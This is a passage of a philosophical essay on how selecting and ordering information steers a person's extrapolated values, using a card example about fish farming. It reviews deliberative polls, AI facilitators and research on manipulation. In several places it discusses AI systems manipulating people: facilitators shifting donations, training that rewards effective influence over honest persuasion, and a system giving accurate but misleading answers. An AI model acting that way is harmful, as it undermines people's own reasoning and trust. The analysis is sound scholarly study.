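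Fishkin and his coauthors argue that this return to earlier views doesn't undermine a public consultation, because memories fade and the aim is to learn what people think while the arguments are fresh. That is reasonable for a recommendation to a government, but less reassuring if an AI will act for years on what Ana concluded one weekend. Her informed verdict may still be the better guide if she changed back because she forgot the facts, but it may not be if she had only adopted it under the influence of a friendly group. Reminding her of the facts without bringing the group back together could show which explanation is right.

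### Reading, listening and talking

A deliberative poll combines reading, expert sessions and conversation. If reading changes people's views most, the people who write the briefing have the most influence, but if conversation does, we should worry more about the groups and moderators. Fishkin and colleagues cite two studies that separated these parts and found that people who only received information changed their views little or not at all.

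Cynthia Farrar and her coauthors ran one of these studies in New Haven, Connecticut. Everyone received briefing materials on two issues, expanding the local airport and sharing tax revenue between towns. Half the participants discussed the airport first and the other half started with revenue sharing, so comparing the two groups midway showed the effect of discussion beyond that of the briefing materials. The effect was small for the airport, which was already a prominent local issue, and much larger for revenue sharing, which was not.

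Robert Goodin and Simon Niemeyer found a different pattern when they followed 12 members of a citizens' jury on the future of a track through the rainforest in Queensland, Australia. The jurors' views changed mostly while they were visiting the site, reading and questioning experts, before they formally began to deliberate. The two findings may be compatible, because the jurors did much more than read. A printed briefing seems to change views little by itself, but it remains unclear how much of the remaining change comes from experts and how much from fellow citizens.

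Moderators can also influence participants, as they did in an experiment by Paolo Spada and James Vreeland when they departed from neutrality. The make-up of the groups may matter less than one would expect. Kimmo Grönlund and his colleagues grouped Finns who already agreed about immigration and gave them a briefing, moderators and rules for discussion, and the groups did not become more extreme. Random grouping is still worthwhile because it takes little effort and removes a choice from the organisers. Researchers have focused less on varying the briefing, though this would be the most direct test of how far its writers can steer people.

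### Choosing the witnesses

Ireland's Citizens' Assembly of 2016 to 2018 spent five weekends considering what to do about the constitution's Eighth Amendment, which gave a fetus the same right to life as the pregnant woman and so prohibited nearly all abortions. Ninety-nine members of the public took part, and Mary Laffoy, a Supreme Court judge, chaired the assembly.

Laffoy and her secretariat drew up the programme with an expert advisory group of academics and practitioners, who also helped to choose the speakers. A committee of the two campaigns might have chosen them instead. Members heard from doctors, lawyers and ethicists. The public sent in thousands of submissions, and 17 advocacy groups and other organisations on different sides later addressed the assembly.

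Anti-abortion campaigners complained that the selection of experts was unbalanced. They objected in particular to the invitation to the British Pregnancy Advisory Service, a charity that provides abortions. The charity knew how abortion services work, but it also had a view about whether women should be able to use them. Giving the campaigns equal time could not answer this complaint, because the complaint was about who spoke as an expert.

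In the final ballots, 64% of members who voted favoured allowing abortion without restriction as to reason, usually with a limit on how late in pregnancy. In a 2018 referendum, 66% of voters chose to remove the amendment. This result suggests that the assembly's views were fairly close to the public's, but it cannot show that the witnesses were balanced, because members might have voted the same way after hearing slanted testimony.

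Organisers have to decide whether witnesses should inform people or try to persuade them, how to find and choose witnesses, and what form the evidence should take. *Experts and evidence in deliberation* (Roberts, Lightbody and colleagues, 2020), a case study of citizens' juries on wind farms in Scotland, points out that organisers have little guidance on such decisions. *Experts* (Lightbody and Roberts, 2019) raises the more basic questions of who counts as an expert and what counts as evidence. For a hearing on fish farming, one organiser might call a biologist who studies pain in trout, and another a farmer who has handled trout for thirty years.

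Organisers may also fail to get the witnesses they want. A volunteer from a small charity might have to take unpaid leave to attend, while a company can send a spokesman on full pay. *Inclusion and diversity among expert witnesses in deliberative mini-publics* (2022) notes that organisers don't consistently report what they do about such barriers. It recommends that they publish how they identified and recruited people for every role. Critics would also benefit from seeing who declined.

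### Giving parts of the process to AI

Human moderators are expensive, so some organisers now use software instead. In 2021, 962 Americans discussed climate and energy in online groups on a platform developed at Stanford, while 661 others only answered the questionnaires. The platform limited each turn to 45 seconds, prompted quiet participants to speak, and asked each group whether it had covered the arguments. According to *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation*, participants' views changed significantly on 66 of 72 questions, almost always towards doing more about climate change. Democrats also became more supportive of new nuclear plants.

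Learning the facts about climate change could well have had this effect, but so could a slanted briefing. Comparing participants with the control group can't separate the two explanations, because the control group received no briefing. A better test would include a third group with a briefing that a different committee had approved.

Gelauff and colleagues, who developed the platform, describe two randomised trials that other researchers ran to test it. In Finland, people deliberated with a human moderator, either face to face or by video, or on the platform without one. Their opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three groups. A trial in Nepal, which used only audio, had mostly similar results. Software can apparently replace a moderator without much effect on the result, at least when its designers keep it restrained. The platform can also privately suggest to a participant an argument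 that the group has hardly discussed. This may correct an omission, but it gives the software some control over what people hear.

AI facilitators that join the conversation can have more influence. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) asked 879 people, in groups of three, to discuss charities by text for five minutes and then divide real donations among them. The language models that facilitated some of the discussions did not significantly increase agreement, but they shifted the share that some charities received by up to 5.5 percentage points. Participants preferred having a facilitator, and they trusted the process more under the same conditions in which the models shifted donations. The analysis that found these shifts was unplanned, so it needs repeating.

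An AI can also write a statement on behalf of a group. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute, explains how Google DeepMind's "Habermas Machine" does this. The machine generates many possible statements, predicts how each participant would rank them, and holds a simulated election to choose one. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports that people rated the machine's statements as clearer and fairer than those of human mediators. It also cites a study of 1,850 Germans, who were less willing to take part in deliberation if AI facilitated it. The machine's designer chooses the voting rule, and this choice can decide a close result, as we saw with the different versions of Ana.

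Other experiments use AI to supply the information. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) recruited 4,088 Americans to each talk to one of six language models, most about a policy topic and the rest about travel. They compared the resulting changes of opinion on 65 proposals with the changes in four earlier deliberative polls. Proposals that gained support in the polls also tended to gain it in the policy conversations, while the travel conversations showed no such pattern. But the gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed by 0.31 points in the polls and didn't narrow after the conversations. A ten-minute conversation with a chatbot may convey some of the same considerations as a weekend of deliberation without making people take their opponents more seriously.

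Hewitt and his coauthors propose using deliberative polls as a standard for judging whether an AI's influence is legitimate. They concede that experts still have to choose what goes into a poll's briefing, and that an AI might sometimes inform people better than a poll did. If a briefing left out something important, an AI that mentioned it could move people in the opposite direction from the poll and be judged less legitimate as a result.

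### What opponents can vouch for

Vetting is the main thing these bodies add to a briefing by one fair-minded author. Suppose a fish-welfare campaigner and a fish farmer must both approve Ana's briefing. Each wants to catch the other's omissions, and each can refuse to sign if the briefing leaves out a strong argument or words it weakly. Their joint approval gives Ana evidence of fairness that no single author could provide, and she can understand that evidence without knowing anything about fish.

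People outside the committee have no such veto. Suppose a fifth card, E, described factories in West Africa that turn fish local people could have eaten into feed for farms elsewhere, and that it would move Ana by +3. Neither adviser has studied fish feed, so neither notices that the card is missing. Including it would raise her average verdict over all orders from −0.47 to about +0.8. A West African fisher on the committee would have insisted on including it. Participants can raise new points in their groups, and someone in the 40 groups may think of one that the advisers forgot. But a random sample of American voters is unlikely to include anyone who depends on those fish.

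A large sample doesn't correct a fault in the briefing either, because everyone reads the same one. If 500 people like Ana all read the cards in the same order, the effect of that order doesn't cancel out across the group. The organisers could instead print two versions that open with opposite sides and give each to half the participants. Comparing the two halves would also show how much the order mattered. Printing a second version costs little, and the New Haven researchers did something similar with their two topics.

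### From a sample to one person

Much of this procedure could also be used to extrapolate one person's values. Opponents can vet a briefing for Ana as easily as for 500 people, fact-checkers can answer her questions, and she can give her verdict in private. But a deliberative poll averages results across groups, so a domineering member of one group has little effect when there are 40. Ana would sit in only one group, so such a member could affect her verdict much more.

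Assemblies also start with a set question. The Irish parliament gave the assembly its topics, and there were organised campaigns on both sides of the abortion debate. Someone trying to work out what Ana wants from her life would have no set question, and nobody would be there to argue for a career she had never considered.

These bodies are intended partly to provide public legitimacy. People who dislike an assembly's recommendation may still accept it because the members were people like them and the proceedings were open. Ana has less reason to accept a verdict about her own values on those grounds. She would want to know whether the verdict was right about her, which a fair process does not guarantee.

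An AI could try to avoid relying on a single group by simulating Ana in many groups, but language models have not been good at imitating how people change their minds. Wali and Tayyab (2026), in *Before You Poll with LLMs*, gave five models balanced briefings and the demographic profiles of participants in America in One Room, then compared how simulated and real participants' attitudes towards the opposing party changed on a scale from 0 to 10. The real participants became 0.21 points less hostile, while GPT-5.1's simulated participants became 0.50 points more hostile. Three other models produced drops in hostility five to seven times as large as the human one, and DeepSeek V3 produced almost no change.

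The comparison disadvantages the models because the real participants also spent a weekend talking to their opponents. If reading alone changes people as little as the earlier studies suggest, DeepSeek's lack of change may be the most realistic result, though perhaps by accident. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min et al., 2026) tested six models against a real deliberative poll. The simulated citizens exchanged arguments and often changed their positions, but they did not reproduce how the real panel's opinions changed. The paper suggests using such discussions to find arguments and perspectives instead. A simulated discussion might have reminded Ana's advisers about fish feed even if the participants' opinions didn't change realistically.

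As a check, Wali and Tayyab also replaced the policy briefings with articles on subjects such as pasta, gardening and chess, and the participants simulated by both models they tested became 0.75 points less hostile to the other party. The designer could run the same check by giving one simulated Ana the four cards and another an article about pasta. If both changed their views of fish farming by the same amount, he would have no reason to think that the cards had caused the change.

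## Whether unavoidable selection amounts to manipulation

Each of the six procedures leaves somebody a decision to make. A designer who can order Ana's cards freely and also leave out C or D has a steering range of 8.5, which can be compared with the ranges below.

| Procedure | What choice remains | Who holds it | Steering range in the card example | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random or averaged orders | The pool, and what counts as one item | The designer | 2.9 with averaging | Omitting a card or splitting one |
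| Telling everything | Order, format and padding | The designer | 8.25, or 10.5 with padding | Limited attention |
| Letting the person lead | The opening page, the map of topics, the content of answers | The person and whoever answers her | 8.25 if the designer can set her first leaning | Questions she never thinks to ask |
| Opposing advocates | The question, the sides, who speaks first | The organiser of the hearing | 4.6 with short turns, 7.9 with long ones | Unequal skill, and facts that suit neither side |
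| A curriculum fixed in advance | Everything, until registration | Whoever drafts it | 8.25 before registration if he can predict Ana, 0 afterwards | An accurate model of the reader |
| Deliberative polls and assemblies | Topics, briefing and witnesses | Organisers and their advisers | No full range, but one missing card moves the average by 1.2 | Omissions that no adviser notices |

### Where the discretion goes

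Each procedure takes one decision away from the designer and makes another more important. The designer usually still decides what goes into the pool, how to divide it into items or how to frame the question, because the designer has to make these choices before applying any rule.

In the card example, the designer's discretion can shrink as well as move around. Suppose he has to show Ana all four cards and average over every order, but may still split A or B in two. Splitting A as before gives an average of +0.39, and splitting B in the same way gives −1.16. His range has fallen from 8.5 to about 1.55, less than a fifth of what it was. The range still includes zero, so on a question as close as this one he can choose which side she comes down on.

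### Counting the selections

A designer who picks 20 items from a pool of 1,000 has about 3.4 × 10^41 possible selections. Specifying one of them takes about 138 bits, where a bit is one yes-or-no choice. Choosing the order of the 20 items adds another 61 bits.

A public lottery takes all of these away from him. Yudkowsky imagines rolling thirteen dice to set the random starting numbers of an AI program. Thirteen dice give about 34 bits, so a lottery for Ana's 20 items would need 54 dice, and more if it also set their order.

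But the designer still chooses the pool. If he selected its 1,000 items from an archive of a million, specifying his choice would take about 11,400 bits, more than 80 times as many as the lottery removed.

Bits measure how many options the designer has, not how far he can move anyone. Whether to include card D is a single bit, yet it reverses Ana's average verdict, while thousands of bits used to choose among the Latin names of fish would have no effect. The designer can also influence her verdict through the make-up of the pool, without interfering with the draw. Suppose that each of the 1,000 items moves Ana by one point, for or against a phase-out, and that she gives full weight to all 20 that she reads. If half the pool is on each side, a lottery leaves her in favour 41% of the time, against 41% of the time, and exactly undecided otherwise. If 600 items favour a phase-out, she ends in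 favour about 76% of the time, and if 700 do, about 95%.

### The argument that every procedure manipulates

Some people will draw a harsher conclusion from all this. Their argument might run as follows:

1. People can attend to only so much, so any procedure for informing them selects some true things over others, or gives some of them more prominence.
2. What a procedure selects affects the verdict.
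3. To influence someone's verdict by selection is to manipulate them.
4. Therefore every exposure procedure manipulates.

The first premise is hard to deny, because even when a list is short enough to read in full, somebody has divided it into items and worded them. The second premise is often true, but some verdicts stay the same under any reasonable selection, as Ana's did when her attention declined only slightly.

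The argument depends mostly on its third premise, and ordinary life is full of counterexamples to it. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, mentions a passenger who shouts to warn the driver of an accident. The passenger could have said thousands of true things about the road, the weather and the engine, and nobody thinks he did anything wrong by picking the one that would make the driver brake.

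Klenk also gives a practical reason to resist very broad definitions of manipulation. The definition we adopt determines which cases we look for and what we build. If it is too broad, designers face so many demands that they can't tell which ones matter. A definition that counts every lesson as manipulation would put an honest lottery and a rigged reading order in the same category, and a designer who accepted it would have no reason to prefer the lottery.

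### What the main accounts count as manipulation

Manipulation is often placed somewhere between rational persuasion and coercion. Klenk thinks this is too loose to identify it, and cites an example from the philosopher Robert Noggle. Dressing smartly for a job interview is neither rational persuasion nor coercion, but it doesn't seem manipulative either. More specific accounts disagree about what makes manipulation wrong, so it helps to apply them to the same three influences.

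- A *lottery* picks two of Ana's four cards.
- A *librarian* with five minutes to spare gives her an honest summary of all four, leaving out most of the detail.
- A *campaigner* who wants fish farming to end shows her the cards in the order A-C-D-B because he has worked out that this gives the highest verdict.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein holds that an effort to influence people is manipulative to the extent that it doesn't sufficiently engage their powers of reflection. The lottery isn't an effort to move Ana in either direction, and its cards give her something to think about, as does the librarian's summary. The campaigner is a mixed case. He relies on her attention running down, which she wouldn't weigh as a reason, but she does read four facts and think about each.

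List's example of national service is harder for this account to explain. The person reflects at every step and reasons validly, and whoever sets the agenda relies on this. If that is manipulation, as List calls it, it uses the person's reflection rather than bypassing it.

In a 1996 paper, Noggle compares a person's beliefs, desires and emotions to levers that have ideal settings. On his account, an influencer manipulates someone by trying to move the levers away from the settings the influencer believes are right for that person. A lottery doesn't manipulate anyone in this sense, because it doesn't try to do anything. The librarian doesn't either, because the librarian tries to give each fact the attention it deserves. The campaigner's order leads Ana to give card A eight times the weight she would have given it in last place. He is manipulating her if he thinks that livelihoods deserve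 as much attention as pain, but not if he sincerely believes that pain deserves far more.

The zealot is therefore judged less harshly than the cynic, even though Ana reads the same cards in the same order either way. That may be a fair judgment of their characters, but it does little to protect Ana. It is also especially awkward for value extrapolation, because the procedure was supposed to determine how much weight she should give to fish pain.

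Klenk prefers a criterion of indifference, under which a manipulator wants some effect and picks his method because it works, without caring whether it shows the person good reasons. The designer who sets up a lottery isn't after a particular verdict. The librarian chose her facts for their bearing on Ana's question, though the same words from someone whose pay depended on the verdict might fail the test. The campaigner clearly fails it, because he would have changed the order if his calculations had shown that A-C-D-B turned Ana against a phase-out. The librarian would have kept her summary in a similar case.

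This account seems the most useful for judging designers. It covers the agenda-setter, who chooses a path because of the verdict it leads to, and we can apply it without deciding how much fish pain matters. It also explains what is worrying about training AI systems to change people's minds. Klenk points out that rewarding effective influence creates an incentive to abandon rational persuasion for whatever works better. The account's weakness is that it depends on why somebody chose a method, which outsiders can rarely see. Records would help, because a designer shown to have simulated all 24 orders and registered the one with the highest verdict would struggle to defend that choice as good teaching.

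The last account, from Daniel Susser and his coauthors, defines manipulation as hidden influence, which the person isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. Klenk asks what has to be hidden. It might be the intended result, the psychological mechanism, or how somebody produced the message. On that third reading, any unlabelled AI text would be manipulative.

A lottery held in public hides nothing. Whether the summary hides anything depends on how we answer his question. Ana knows that the librarian left things out, but not what they were. If that makes the influence hidden, then all summaries are manipulative, as are library catalogues, and the third premise stands. It seems more sensible to ask whether she knows that something is missing and can request it. The campaigner shows her the order but conceals his reason for it, so he manipulates her until he tells her the reason. Disclosure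 seems too easy a remedy. Klenk notes that some conceptions treat manipulation as a kind of social pressure, which people may notice. His example is a health app that openly tells its user to be ashamed of a meal.

A public lottery is not manipulation under any of these accounts, and neither is an honest summary, on a reasonable reading. The campaigner can count as manipulative under all of them, at least if he is a cynic. Selection alone is therefore not manipulation, and the argument for impossibility fails at its third premise. This is more reassuring for the designer than for Ana. If the lottery gave her B and then D, she would end at −5.5 even though nobody had manipulated her, and she would still have no good reason to trust the result.

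### Knowing what each choice will do

Unavoidable selection is easiest to excuse when the person selecting doesn't know its effects, but an AI with a good model of Ana would know them. Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler discuss a similar predicament in *Nudge* (2008), where the director of a school cafeteria learns that what children eat depends on how she arranges the food, though she has to arrange it somehow. They call the way options are presented "choice architecture", and argue that since some choice architecture is inevitable, it makes no sense to object to it as such. They think the director should arrange the food to make the children better off.

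They consider two ways she might try to avoid influencing the children's choices. She could arrange the food at random, but then children at some schools would eat worse than children at others. She could try to give them what they would choose on their own, but that depends on how the food is arranged. Ana has the same problem when she arranges facts.

Critics accept that influence is inevitable but deny that this does much to justify deliberate influence. The philosopher T. M. Wilkinson argues that manipulation requires intention, so it isn't inevitable just because influence is. Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch object to deliberately exploiting flaws in people's decision-making, even when it benefits them, and they think it matters whether an influence comes from circumstances or from someone trying to control the choice.

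The defenders can answer that once the director knows the effects, leaving them to chance is also a choice. Yudkowsky makes much the same point about the builders of a powerful AI: "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." He adds that a bird chirping outside the programmers' window might alter the future as much as anything they intend, but that they can still try not to be jerks about the choices they have.

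Both sides seem right about the cafeteria, but Thaler and Sunstein's advice is hard to apply to extrapolation. The cafeteria director knows roughly what is good for children, so she can justify putting the fruit first by citing their health. A designer who arranges Ana's cards "for her benefit" has no comparable justification, because the procedure was meant to discover what she would count as a benefit, and he would be relying on his own view of fish farming instead.

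The designer can choose a rule without consulting his predictions of its outcome. Yudkowsky suggests a test for such rules. He imagines terrorists who are writing a superintelligent program and sincerely want not to ruin the future, asks what advice he would give them, and tries to follow it himself. Advice that favours the adviser by name doesn't count. Likewise, a designer who wants fish farming to end should adopt the rule he would want a fish farmers' association to follow if it were informing Ana. He presumably wouldn't advise the association to search all 24 orders for the one it liked best. The test is less effective against rules that treat both sides alike but still favour one of them. Shuffling does this when one side's case is a chain of reasoning and the other's is a set of separate facts.

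### Settling for approximate neutrality

Even a designer who manipulates nobody has to decide what his procedure should aim at. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue that an AI can't be perfectly neutral about politics but should try to come close. They say perfect neutrality is impossible because the ideal of neutrality already favours values such as tolerance, the middle of the political spectrum is itself a position, doing nothing tends to help the stronger side, and nobody can fully verify the intentions behind an action or all its consequences. They borrow the idea that neutrality can still be a matter of degree from the philosopher Joseph Raz.

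The paper describes eight techniques for approximating neutrality. In a single answer, an AI can refuse, say something related but uncontroversial, set out all the reasonable views, or label its own bias. Across many answers, it can treat all users alike, reflect each user's own outlook, or publish an account of its leanings. The remaining technique is to have many systems with different biases, so that people can compare them.

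Applied to Ana, this approach would treat the steering range as a margin of error. A thermometer that is only accurate to half a degree is still useful. Similarly, if a designer could move her verdict only between +3 and +4.5, he could announce that she favours a phase-out, publish the range, and let critics look for choices he had overlooked. On this view, reducing the range from 8.5 to 1.55 is a real achievement, and it would be enough for many questions. It isn't enough for Ana's, because the range of −1.16 to +0.39 includes verdicts both for and against a phase-out, so an honest designer would report that the procedure can't determine which she favours.

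It is difficult to decide which kind of neutrality to approximate. A procedure could treat all users alike by giving everyone the same information, or it could reflect each user's outlook by giving them more of what they already agree with. A designer who moves closer to one kind may move away from the other.

The researchers' test of AI models illustrates this. They had to decide beforehand which questions called for a plain answer and which for a range of views, and they describe these decisions as subjective. They wanted plain answers about universal human rights and several views on political opinions. The 2024 model Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave several views on 68.8% of the questions about rights, so they judged it too cautious. Someone who thinks those rights are disputable might have praised it for neutrality.

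Fisher and colleagues cite evidence that a biased model can influence people's political decisions even when they know about the bias. Publishing the range might therefore do little for Ana while she is reading, but it would warn anyone about to act on her verdict.

### Comparing with semi-ideal conditions

Another response is to judge a selection by whether it brings the person closer to what she would think if she had time to consider everything relevant. Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, proposes a standard of this kind for AI, under which a statement is manipulative if it leads people away from the choices they would endorse in "semi-ideal" conditions, with all the relevant information and enough time to deliberate.

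The standard concerns effects, not intentions. Tarsney prefers this because philosophers disagree about whether AI systems have intentions, and because a system that can talk people into buying a harmful product is dangerous whatever is going on inside it. The standard also applies to true statements. One of his examples is a news channel that reports an endless series of crimes by members of one group without saying that the group commits more crimes than others. He thinks people tolerate a good deal of such selective truth-telling from one another because their abilities are roughly equal, and that an AI could do much more harm with carefully selected truths.

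He makes the standard depend on what the person would endorse, so that nobody has to decide what is objectively good for her. Otherwise, an AI might exaggerate the short-term benefits of exercise to get people to the gym. He also wants the conditions modest enough that we could put people in them, or come close, and see what they choose.

On this view, selecting facts is often the opposite of manipulation. A good teacher's selection moves a student towards what she would think after studying the subject properly. As a rough example, Ana would end at −1 if she had time to give all four cards their full weight. Suppose she starts undecided, at 0. A designer who shows her only A and C takes her to +5, moving her from one point away from that benchmark to six. Showing her all four cards takes her to −0.47 on average across orders, which is closer to the benchmark than where she started.

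A single honest lottery, however, will probably leave Ana further from −1 than she was at the start. Of the twelve ways to draw two of the four cards in order, eight have this result. Only one, D followed by A, brings her closer, and it lands on −1 exactly. The lottery is not manipulation under the accounts that look at intentions, but under a strict test of effects it usually would be. It would do better if we judged it by its average result, which is −0.375. But Ana gets only one draw, so she might reasonably prefer the strict test.

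The main objection is that someone has to set up the semi-ideal conditions. They must judge which information is relevant and present it to Ana in some order, so the benchmark may have a steering range of its own. Tarsney could reply that having enough time would reduce the problem, since people could reread and reconsider. If that raised the weight of each later card to 90% of the one before, Ana's verdict on all four cards would lie between about −2.2 and +0.5, depending on the order. This range includes both negative and positive verdicts, so it doesn't show which side she is on. But the designer who showed her only A and C would still fail the standard, because +5 is far outside the range. The standard can therefore detect gross selection even without a single answer to compare with, though it is less help with the small selections that decide close questions.

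Ana could also try to apply the standard herself. Tarsney discusses a suggestion by Owain Evans and colleagues that users of a truthful AI ask it whether they would significantly change their minds after a day of independent research. He warns that people often have no chance to ask, and that a capable system might discourage them from asking or give an accurate but misleading answer. He suggests separate defensive systems that add missing context to what an AI tells people. These would make concealment harder, though whoever trains such a system decides which context counts as missing.

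### Letting Ana choose the procedure

If every procedure has drawbacks, perhaps Ana should decide which ones to accept. Yudkowsky wanted an AI to act on people's wishes "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated". Before working out what Fred wants, the AI would find out which of his desires he wants it to count. Fred might want to kill Steve out of hatred, but also believe that hatred is never a good reason to kill and hope to outgrow it. The AI would then leave out the hatred because Fred wants it left out, not because the programmers do.

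Ana can use the same authority to rule out the effect of reading order. If she also chooses how to remove it, she has thought about the influence and agreed to the remedy, and nothing is hidden from her. This addresses much of what makes influence objectionable under the accounts of manipulation.

Her authority is less clear when the choice is harder, such as what belongs in the pool or which advocates to hear. She might want to learn more before deciding, but then some procedure has to inform her about procedures, and she could ask who chose that one. A committee electing a chair has the same problem in deciding who should chair the election. Critics of theories that rely on idealised wishes raise this regress as an objection. They argue that the actual person may be ignorant or torn about how to idealise herself, and that any idealised version of her who could decide is already the product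 of some way of idealising her.

Asking the person afterwards whether she approves of the order in which she received the information doesn't end the regress, because she may approve of whichever order she happened to get. Sufficiently thorough brainwashing would produce the same approval.

It is also unclear why her views about procedures should outrank her other views. Suppose she approves of a course and then learns that it will leave her indifferent to the village where she grew up. She could accept the result because she accepted the method, but she could just as reasonably conclude that the method is flawed.

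The regress might be harmless if less depended on each further choice. Suppose that choosing how to choose gives a designer only a fifth of the influence he would have had by choosing directly, and likewise at every level above. His range would then fall from 8.5 to below 0.1 after three steps, and further levels could be ignored. But nothing guarantees that influence shrinks this way. If the choice is between a course that opens with A and one that opens with B, whoever influences it has nearly as much influence as he would have had by choosing directly.

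Yudkowsky recognised that different reasonable starting points might lead to different final schemes, each the best by its own standard. His response was "okay. Whatever", provided that people liked where they ended up. This is understandable, since the alternative may be never to begin. Another, less resigned answer is that Ana may not have settled what she values on some questions, so there is nothing yet for a procedure to find. She would then have to decide, and the designer could tell her so and leave the decision to her.

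### Arguments and mere changes of mind

Ana would benefit from a standard that rules out some influences regardless of the verdict they lead to. Arbital's distinction between valid arguments and those that merely change our minds is meant to provide one, but it is doubtful whether anyone can draw this distinction without presupposing the values in question.

Logic alone can't draw the line between selection and manipulation. List's reader made no invalid inference in reaching either conclusion about national service. Logic shows that the reader can't keep all five claims, but not which of them to give up.

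An independent truth about what is right would let us distinguish legitimate influence from manipulation. Arbital compares judging what is right with counting apples on a table. A pill that made you think there were seven would not add an apple, and a pill that made murder seem right would not make it right. The comparison explains how people can be mistaken about their values. But we can say what makes a count of apples correct without mentioning which influences on the counter are legitimate, whereas on Arbital's theory, what is right depends partly on which arguments ought to move us. We would therefore need to know which influences are legitimate before we could work out what is right and use it to check them.

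Under a more promising test, a method fails if it would have worked equally well for the opposite conclusion. A pattern of pixels that could make people believe anything fails. So does steering people by the order in which they get information, since A-C-D-B and B-D-C-A use the same trick for opposite ends. The test needs hardly any assumptions about values, but it isn't enough on its own. A drug that could only make people cruel would pass, because it couldn't be used to make them kind. The test also rejects some influences that most of us would keep. For example, someone who spends a year in a fishing village comes to care about the people there, but she would have come to care about different people if she had gone somewhere else.

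Drawing the line therefore requires some values, but they don't have to be the ones in dispute. People on both sides of the argument about fish farming could agree that reading order is not a reason to hold a view and that the cruelty drug doesn't educate anyone. They might still disagree about whether Ana should spend a month nursing an injured trout. One side would say that she had finally understood what fish are like, and the other that anybody grows fond of an animal they look after. A designer can exclude the influences that both sides reject without favouring either, but he takes a side if he decides whether Ana should nurse the trout.

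### Acting only where fair procedures agree

The most cautious response is to act only on conclusions that several good procedures share, rather than trying to find the best procedure. This is similar to Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI hold back where the spread of extrapolated results is large. A designer could extrapolate Ana's views using averaging, a balanced hearing and a curriculum drafted by both sides, and act only if she ended on the same side each time.

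With all four cards, averaging over every order gives −0.47, averaging two short hearings gives −0.19, and alternate striking gives −0.25 or −1, depending on who strikes first. Averaging her own inquiries from opposite starting leanings gives about −0.4. The margins are small, but every procedure leaves her opposed to a phase-out, so no designer could reverse her verdict just by choosing among them.

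However, the procedures all use the same four cards. Adding card E, about fish meal from West Africa, changes her average over all orders to about +0.8. Agreement between procedures is good evidence that a result isn't an accident of order, but it does little to show whether they all omit a relevant fact. To check for that, the designer would need separate teams to put together separate pools of cards, and even those teams might share blind spots.

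Somebody also has to decide which procedures are fair enough to count. A designer who wants nothing to change can add an eccentric procedure that is likely to disagree with the others, and one who wants action can leave out the procedures that disagree. Even when everyone is honest, requiring unanimity can leave many questions open. Suppose there are six procedures, and each independently has a 90% chance of giving the answer that Ana would reach on the fullest reflection. All six would give that answer only 53% of the time. They would almost never all give the opposite answer, so the rule would avoid nearly all mistakes but leave almost half of all questions open.

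Leaving a question open isn't neutral either, because fish farms continue to operate while the AI waits. Yudkowsky's preference for heeding warnings over positive instructions helps somewhat. If there were an 80% chance that our distant future selves would place enormous value on cheesecake, for reasons we couldn't understand, he thought this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying it. This preference works well when one option is irreversible. But with fish farming, both sides can say they are preventing something, either the suffering of fish or the loss of a livelihood. Whoever words the question then decides which side has to win agreement and which only has to block it.

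Yudkowsky had second thoughts in the same document, worrying that rules requiring wide agreement would create too much inertia if an AI began with them, because people would find it hard to move far from the programmers' first solution. If no proposal to replace it could win enough agreement, the programmers' choices would stay in force simply because they came first.
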